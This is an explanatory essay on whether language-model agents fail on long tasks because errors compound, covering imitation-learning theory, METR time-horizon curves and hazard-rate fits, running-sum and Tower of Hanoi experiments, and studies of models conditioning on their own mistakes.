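A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that when a model writes out its reasoning, it sometimes reaches a wrong answer, notices the problem and corrects it. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Another commenter answers that LeCun might fall back on the claim that a model's text becomes less like the human text it learned from as it gets longer. This is true in a statistical sense, and the commenter derives it from the small differences between the two at each token. But as the post's author replies,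 a text can be very unlike anything in the training data and still make sense.

That exchange leaves open how often agents recover from errors. LeCun's formula would accurately describe an agent that never recovers, but not one that usually does. To settle the matter, Miranda proposes measuring success at different lengths for models that have a program checking their work, and comparing the results with both formulas, but he reports no results.

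### When a mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

So far, a run has counted as a failure after a single lasting mistake, but some failures are worse than others. In the 200-invoice example, one agent might copy the amounts into separate rows while another keeps a running total. If both get 99% of steps right, each has a 13% chance of a perfect result. On average, the copying agent makes two wrong entries, while the other produces about 114 wrong totals, because every total from its first mistake onward is wrong (ignoring the rare case in which two mistakes cancel out).

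The gap between the two agents widens as the task gets longer. With 20 invoices, the copying agent makes 0.2 wrong entries on average and the other agent gets about 2 totals wrong. With 40 invoices, the averages are 0.4 and about 7. Doubling the number of invoices doubles the number of wrong results when errors are separate, but nearly quadruples it when they carry forward.

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy an expert's actions, derived this result long before language models became agents. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a skilled driver who always stayed in the middle of the road. The program learns how to steer from there. One bad turn takes it towards the verge, where it has never seen anybody drive, so it is likely to steer badly again and move even further from the road.

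*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a theorem by Ross and Bagnell on how errors add up when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose that, in situations the expert reaches, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, and that each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For some tasks, the excess does grow this fast.

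*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. If the learner has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, since it has to get the previous t − 1 steps right. In the worst case it never recovers, and has the maximum loss of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives an expected total loss of at most T²ε, and never more than T, because there are only T steps. The T² arises because the learner has T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

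The bound improves if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert could get the car back on the road within a few steps, u is a small number that doesn't depend on T, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, T²ε is 100, while uTε is 0.5 if a mistake adds at most 5 to the cost. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

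This better bound holds only if ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself, including those that follow from its own mistakes. A program trained only on examples of good driving may have a low error rate in the middle of the road and a high one at the edge. Ross and colleagues therefore propose a training method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones. The cycle then repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

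*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a version of LeCun's argument that relies on the same mechanism. If a model analyzing a chess game writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it continues as though this were true. Chess books almost never contain such a mistake, and the commenter who made the argument thought that fixing the problem would require a collection of models' mistakes, with corrections, many times larger than the internet. That is probably too pessimistic, since training by trial and error lets a model encounter the consequences of its own mistakes without anyone writing the corrections by hand.

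Even without such training, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert doesn't have to grow with the square of the task length, T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reexamines plain copying from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra train the learner with the logarithmic loss, also used to train language models, which penalizes the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Their analysis bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, rather than adding up separate errors at each step. They assume that the learner can in principle represent the expert's behavior, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner uses the same learned rules at every step. Under these assumptions, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. If the total reward also has a fixed range whatever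 the task's length, the bound doesn't depend on T.

Longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. This can offset the added chance of failure from each extra step. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot and an Atari-playing agent on runs of different lengths, performance relative to the expert stayed level or improved slightly with length. A simplified test with text-generating transformers gave a broadly similar result, with more exceptions.

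Foster and colleagues' assumptions don't fit language models neatly. People don't always continue the same text in the same way, and the paper proves that when experts act with some randomness, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Still, the result undermines the idea that a model has a fixed error rate e that we can compound over any length. The rate depends in part on the lengths the model trained on.

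### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Researchers have tested whether the simple formula describes real agents by comparing their success on short and long tasks. The main data come from METR, a research organization that runs AI agents on software and research tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

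Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a human one hour would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, as in radioactive decay. This is pⁿ again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Using minutes avoids having to decide what counts as a step, since an hour of work gives the same predicted success rate whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

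Ord could check the proposal because it predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the task, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes.

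Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the human data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

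In a later essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the claim of a constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how long things survive. It has an extra parameter, k, that determines how the hazard changes:

- Success at length t = 2 to the power −(t ÷ 50% horizon)ᵏ

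If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on. If k is below 1, failure becomes less likely the longer the agent has gone without failing. Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. The agreement across all the models convinced Ord, who gave little weight to the better fit because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the one it generalizes.

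The value of k strongly affects any forecast away from the 50% mark. The next table applies the formula to an agent or person with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
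| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k therefore improves the chance of success on very long tasks but reduces reliability on short ones. It also delays the arrival of dependable agents. If time horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does under constant hazard, and about six years after at k = 0.6. According to Ord, newer models have lower hazard at every length, but k has hardly changed, so the ratio between the two horizons hasn't been shrinking.

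The 0.4 seconds is a reason to doubt the top row, because a person who can do ten hours of skilled work with even odds of success doesn't fail one time in a hundred at things that take less than half a second. The data include few very easy tasks, so the curve's shape at that end comes mostly from the formula. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. For the ten-hour agent in the table, that would mean roughly ten minutes instead of half a minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

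Estimates for single models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a low, humanlike k would produce. Ord expected the fit to give a low k, but the fitted value was close to those of the other agents. He couldn't explain this and suspected there was too little data.

### Longer tasks may simply be harder

In all of these curves, a longer task is riskier because it has more chances to fail. But a task that takes a person ten hours usually differs from a ten-minute task in more than length. It may require rare knowledge or a difficult idea, and an agent that lacks it will fail even if it makes no small errors.

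Jacob Hilton builds a model on this possibility in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, named after a standard method for rating players in games such as chess. In his model, a task is as hard as its hardest part, and a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part. He represents this by a contest in which the task draws a quantity of random numbers in proportion to its length, and the agent draws a quantity that reflects its ability. The agent succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own. Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's chance of success is its share of the draws:

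- Success = agent's draws ÷ (agent's draws + task's draws)

At the agent's 50% horizon, both sides get the same number of draws. If the task is twice as long, the agent has a third of the draws and succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 25% under constant hazard. If the task is ten times as long, the agent succeeds about 9% of the time.

Hilton's model implies the S-shaped curve that METR fitted and predicts its steepness. On a scale where the predicted steepness is 1, Hilton found values from 0.71 to 1.13 for the AI models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01 and most others somewhat below 1. He attributes the shortfall to imprecise estimates of task length, which would flatten the curve. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the prediction easier to satisfy. The value for people was 0.56, which is harder to explain this way.

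For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, Hilton's formula gives 91% success on one-hour tasks, 33% on 20-hour tasks and 9% on 100-hour tasks. The Weibull curve for a typical agent gives 84%, 35% and 6%. These predictions are similar over the range where METR has data, although the two accounts of failure are quite different and Hilton's doesn't require mistakes to spread or even accumulate.

He thinks both accounts are incomplete, because constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors and his own model leaves out failures on parts easier than the hardest one. In the comments, Ord calls constant hazard a first approximation and expects something better to replace it. He suggests modeling a task as a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the agent has to pass. Both existing models would be extreme cases of this model.

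### Why success curves can't show that errors spread

METR's curve compares runs on short tasks with runs on different, longer tasks. The data show whether each run succeeded or failed, but not how the risk of failure changed during the run. A falling hazard rate can therefore arise from differences between the tasks, and doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they settle into a task or that they get better at repairing mistakes.

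Ord made this point in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose that an agent's hazard is constant on every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent then succeeds half the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours. If its overall hazard were constant, it would succeed 25% of the time at 5.2 hours and 6% at 10.4 hours. It actually succeeds 36% and 24% of the time, because it fails almost all the hard tasks but still completes many of the easy ones, including about 70% of those that take 5.2 hours. A Weibull curve fitted to these longer tasks would have a k of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, close to the value for real agents, even though the agent's hazard never fell on any task.

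The same caution applies to the contrast between agents and people. METR's data has a separate curve for each model but a single curve for many people. Mixing strong and weak performers flattens a curve, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does, so part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.37 may come from combining people. We therefore can't use the gap to measure how much better people recover.

A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a first error at each step, wouldn't prove that errors spread. An agent that copies invoices into separate rows and an agent that keeps a running total would have identical success curves if they had the same hazard and we counted only perfect results. To find out whether errors spread, a researcher has to check the individual entries or rerun the task with the first mistake corrected.

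## How many simple steps can a model carry out in a row?

Testing whether errors spread requires a task in which every intermediate result is easy to check, so Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total. The prompt gives the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needs, so any failure is in carrying out the steps.

### The running-sum task

The prompt starts with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and reports the new total. Suppose "river" is 14, "chair" is −6 and "bread" is 25, and the model makes a mistake in the second turn.

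| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's total | Turn accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river (14) | 14 | 14 | right | right |
| 2 | chair (−6) | 8 | 9 | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | bread (25) | 33 | 34 | right | wrong |

In turn 3 the model adds 25 to 9 and gets 34. Turn accuracy counts this as right because the update was correct, while task accuracy counts the run as a failure from turn 2 onwards.

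Neither measure gives credit for correcting an earlier mistake. If the model noticed its mistake and answered 33 in turn 3, the change from 9 to 33 would count as a new error in turn accuracy, and the run would still count as failed. The results below therefore show how long models go without a mistake, which may be shorter than the tasks they could finish if they could go back and correct their errors.

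### How long the models lasted

Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. They gave the models one word per turn and told them to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant, a model that completes 15 turns without an error half the time would get about 95.5% of turns right.

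Larger models in both families carried out more steps in a row. This is a little surprising, because the task needs no extra knowledge and the mid-sized models could already do a single step. The researchers suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits for the same calculation, whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this effect by sampling many answers from one model and taking the most common, but this helped only slightly.

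The models stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they had to add a given number to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the number. They seem to have trouble with state tracking, particularly with keeping an exact record while doing something else.

Around 10% of answers broke the required format. The share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote out the addition when the prompt allowed only the total. Sinha and colleagues count these answers as errors, so the horizons partly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions.

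### Why accuracy fell during a run

The models' turn accuracy also got worse as the run went on, which means that they were making new mistakes more often.

There are two obvious explanations. The context gets longer with every turn, and it fills up with the model's own errors. Both happen together in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The amount of text before that turn stayed about the same, whatever the share.

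Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors planted in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns when the history was correct, but their size did not protect them from errors in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but got worse as the researchers planted more errors. This is probably because language models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a long list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples.

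A single wrong value among many right ones seems to act differently. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a 400-step ledger with thinking turned off. For each record, the model did a small calculation and wrote down how many records it had seen. Across 20 runs and 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong. Serval then reran the task and added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without making new counting errors, and 16 to 20 steps later every count was still exactly 10 too high.

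Qwen3-8B could keep a count for 400 steps because it only had to add one to the number on the previous line. A running sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at each step. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the model's accuracy on the small calculations showed no clear change. A test that recorded only whether the whole run succeeded would not have shown that these two results differed.

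### Does reasoning before each answer help?

Sinha and colleagues also tested thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to write out long reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in its history was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step didn't have this effect, and it still got worse when its history contained flawed reasoning and wrong answers.

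They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves less faulty reasoning to imitate. It isn't clear how the thinking models kept the total. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, but a running total has to come either from the previous total or from adding up every value again. The second method would count as an error under turn accuracy whenever the previous total was wrong.

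Asking models to check their work was less successful. Gemma3 did better at first when told to verify its last total in each turn, but the checking used up its context window and its accuracy then collapsed. The thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better for Gemma3. This suits a running sum, where the last total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but few real tasks are like this.

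Later experiments suggest that thinking protects models less than the running-sum result implies. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check these solutions before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on selected problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

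| Model | 2024 problems, no draft | 2024, one wrong draft | 2025 problems, no draft | 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 52% | 19% |

The strongest models lost little, but Qwen3-32B lost 24 percentage points on both sets, even though its family had seemed unaffected in the running-sum test. Most models still did worse when told that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because its solutions are easy to compare. After seeing a failed draft, the models made attempts that were closer to it in structure than their attempts from scratch were. That may be why the two tests gave different results, since a failed solution gives the model a whole line of reasoning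 to follow, whereas an old total is only a number.

Being good at a problem doesn't always protect a model from the effect of an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same problems with and without such an answer. For GPT-4.1 the two accuracies were almost unrelated (correlation 0.13), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

### How many steps fit into one answer?

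The tests so far gave the model one word at a time. Sinha and colleagues also gave it many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested got beyond six words, and DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't add up four. Its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled more than 100.

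The best results in 2025 were 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made an uncorrected mistake about once in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about once in 1,900. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how much models from the same year could differ.

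A list of numbers can be added in parallel, so a future model might learn to do it without writing anything down. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, which theorists believe no fixed number of layers can handle. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. With it, they could handle much longer chains. The failure on two matrices is only weak evidence about depth, because a single product already requires several lookups, multiplications and additions.

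*AI Hedonic Treadmill*, an undated blog post, describes an informal rerun of the running-sum task on other thinking models. It reports 93% "full correctness" over 500 steps for GLM-4 32B and 49% for GPT-OSS-120B, but also that the top models stayed above 80% only for the first 40 to 50 steps. These results contradict each other if "full correctness" means a run without mistakes, so the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

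### Longer chains in 2026

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a model on a chain of 196 tool calls. The task was to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint over 64 rounds, each of which updates four large numbers. In the main test, ordinary programs did the arithmetic, and the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to call them in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. One wrong digit at any point makes the fingerprint wrong.

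At 99% accuracy per call, the simple formula gives a 14% chance that a run succeeds. Of the 34 runs through one provider that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct. Under the formula, that success rate would require about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 sessions produced no fingerprint. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but that is too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

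Many failures had little to do with length. Nearly half of the sessions without an answer ended within the first 24 calls. Several long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful ones did. When the model miscopied a number, the error corrupted everything after it, as in the running sum.

In Pai and Xian's experiments, success depended most on whether the software fed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and collapsed when it didn't. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found a smaller benefit in a different task. Their agents had to move files while receiving messages that someone had switched a file's lock, without being told whether it was now open or shut. Most of the reduction in forbidden commands came from reasoning just before each action. Keeping old reasoning added little for agents that also reasoned at each step, although it helped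 in longer episodes.

The two results may differ because the models learned to work in different ways. In the MD5 test, the model also failed when it received the same reasoning in its ordinary messages instead of its reasoning channel, so the format must have mattered. A long run can apparently fail because of how a provider passes text to the model, which no arithmetic test would detect.

Models have trouble working out the current state from a very long history, even when they are given all of it. In *When Context Changes* (2026), frontier reasoning models failed at this after 2,048 dependent operations, but one of them answered all 40 test questions correctly when given the current state directly.

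Missing information can set off a similar chain of errors. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which each step adds a new number to two earlier results, but the model could see only some earlier results. In one 64-step run, the model made 19 errors at steps where a result it needed was missing. It made another 26 cascade errors, where it added correctly but used an earlier result that was wrong. It made no other calculation errors. In a separate recall task, supplying the missing result raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100%, while irrelevant text of the same length left it at zero.

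### Do agents self-condition too?

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in a collection of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They went through the annotations by hand and counted the runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions that require tools), 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store).

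They warn that deciding whether a step in such a task is correct takes judgment. The pattern also isn't enough to establish the cause. The Alex Turner run, in which the agent stated 81 times that it was waiting, would probably count as self-conditioning by this method. But the agent may have repeated itself because it believed that Alex had the message, and it might have waited just as long if its history had contained no other mistakes. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the history and rerunning the agent.

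Deleting a mistake from the history removes it completely in the running-sum test, but a working agent's mistake may also remain in a file or a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 tasks in which an agent was filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and stopped each one after the agent entered a wrong value. They then edited the history in different ways, left the grid unchanged, and had another model continue.

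With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up right, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value originally. This lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though a clean history had improved accuracy in the running-sum test. The recorded mistake may have been a bad example, but it was also evidence that something in the grid needed fixing.

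### Is it a failure of reasoning or of execution?

Sinha and colleagues designed their task partly to settle an argument about *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models on four puzzles at gradually increasing sizes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and on larger puzzles accuracy dropped to almost zero.

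Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on reasoning. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help in the Tower of Hanoi or in Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people under restrictions, it could make only about four, even though the version with three pairs of people takes just 11 moves.

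Sinha and colleagues reply that a model that follows the right plan for dozens of moves must know the plan, and that it fails later because each further move is another chance to make a mistake. On this view, the experiment with the algorithm supports them, since giving a plan to a model that already has one shouldn't help. The disagreement is partly about what the word "reasoning" means, because Shojaee and colleagues include the ability to follow a known procedure exactly.

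*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a related objection. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models had very high accuracy when asked to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. The full list of 32,767 moves is long, but each move is easy to determine. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the standard program is probably in the training data, so a model can reproduce it without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair point about the program, but it doesn't explain why a model that can also produce the first hundred moves should fail on the rest.

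They argue more convincingly that the models didn't simply run out of room. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on length. They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out unlucky sampling but not accumulated errors, since a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

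The simplest version of the execution account, in which every move has the same chance of error, doesn't fit the results either. A model that solved 95% of 31-move puzzles would still solve about 66% of 255-move puzzles, but the actual decline was much steeper. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, even though the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the whole ten-disk solution. It failed at a stage it had got through in the smaller puzzle, so the number of moves can't be the only thing that matters.

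River Crossing is a harder case for both sides. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped the versions with six or more pairs, which can't be solved with a boat that holds three people. But the models also failed the 11-move version, which gives small errors little time to build up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few examples of the puzzle in training. If so, the models lacked knowledge or a plan, and the puzzle is weak evidence about how well they carry out long sequences of steps.

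*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tried to examine the errors more directly by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying how many opening moves the model had to list. It also labelled the disks in random order so that the model couldn't rely on memorized solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer, and the curve matched a formula for small random errors that accumulate. This is a cleaner test than comparing puzzles of different sizes. However, the match doesn't prove that accumulated errors caused the collapse, because quite different kinds of failure can produce similar curves, as they do in METR's data.

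*LEAD* (2026) classifies the mistakes of OpenAI's model o4-mini and finds that the most common kind differs between puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, the model mostly chose the right move but then wrote down the new position incorrectly, often losing track within a long row of identical pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most mistakes were wrong moves. Writing down the wrong position is clearly an execution error, but a wrong move could mean either that the model misapplied a rule it knows or that it didn't know what to do.

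Tests of newer models haven't settled the argument. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles. It treats the collapse as a breakdown of reasoning, but also says that small errors compound rapidly in the Tower of Hanoi, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues say.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) may offer the best evidence on the Tower of Hanoi. It describes how language models solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, by splitting the work into tiny pieces and voting on each. The paper leaves open whether this counts as reasoning. But if models can get every move right when they handle the moves separately, then failing a much shorter puzzle in one go doesn't show that they can't work out the moves.

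## Are long tasks hard because of their length or because their steps depend on each other?

A task can take a person ten hours because it consists of many small separate jobs, because each step needs the result of the last, or because one part is very hard. Errors can pass from one step to the next only where the steps depend on each other, so the reason a task is long affects what can go wrong in it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. But METR measures task length by how long a person takes, which doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

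### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of most of its tasks by timing professionals, who have about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

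An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

- Success at length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because success is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t at 80% success gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

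The same h and β have to fit tasks of every length, so results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. In a March 2026 note, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model got every task under 15 minutes right. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it also fell more slowly at the long end.

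### The figures for 2026

Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was the longest METR had measured by March 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model had nearly saturated the test. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, and none was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

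The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Errors this large probably exaggerate the length of the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be the most overestimated. The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because the model did very well on a few of them.

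Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. METR estimated seven months in 2025, and Cotra puts growth from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, so the four-month figure could apply only to more recent models.

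Progress was weaker on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results look more like a missing ability than an accumulation of small errors.

### Human time and difficulty

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead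 of assuming a fixed increase per doubling.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's did on all 12 measures they report, and the improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the criticism applies more to earlier progress than to recent models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they point out that difficulty may rise at a different rate on tasks longer than those in the current suite.

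The same data offer a clue about why agents fail, because repeated attempts at a task have the same result more often than expected. In 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. That share would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and METR's kind of curve gave the right chance of success. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, six attempts would all agree only about 3% of the time.

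If agents slipped at random, at the same rate on every task, the results would be more mixed than this. The pattern fits better with Jacob Hilton's suggestion that a task is as hard as its hardest part, which a given model either can or can't do. Errors that spread could also produce this pattern if an agent made the same early mistake on every attempt.

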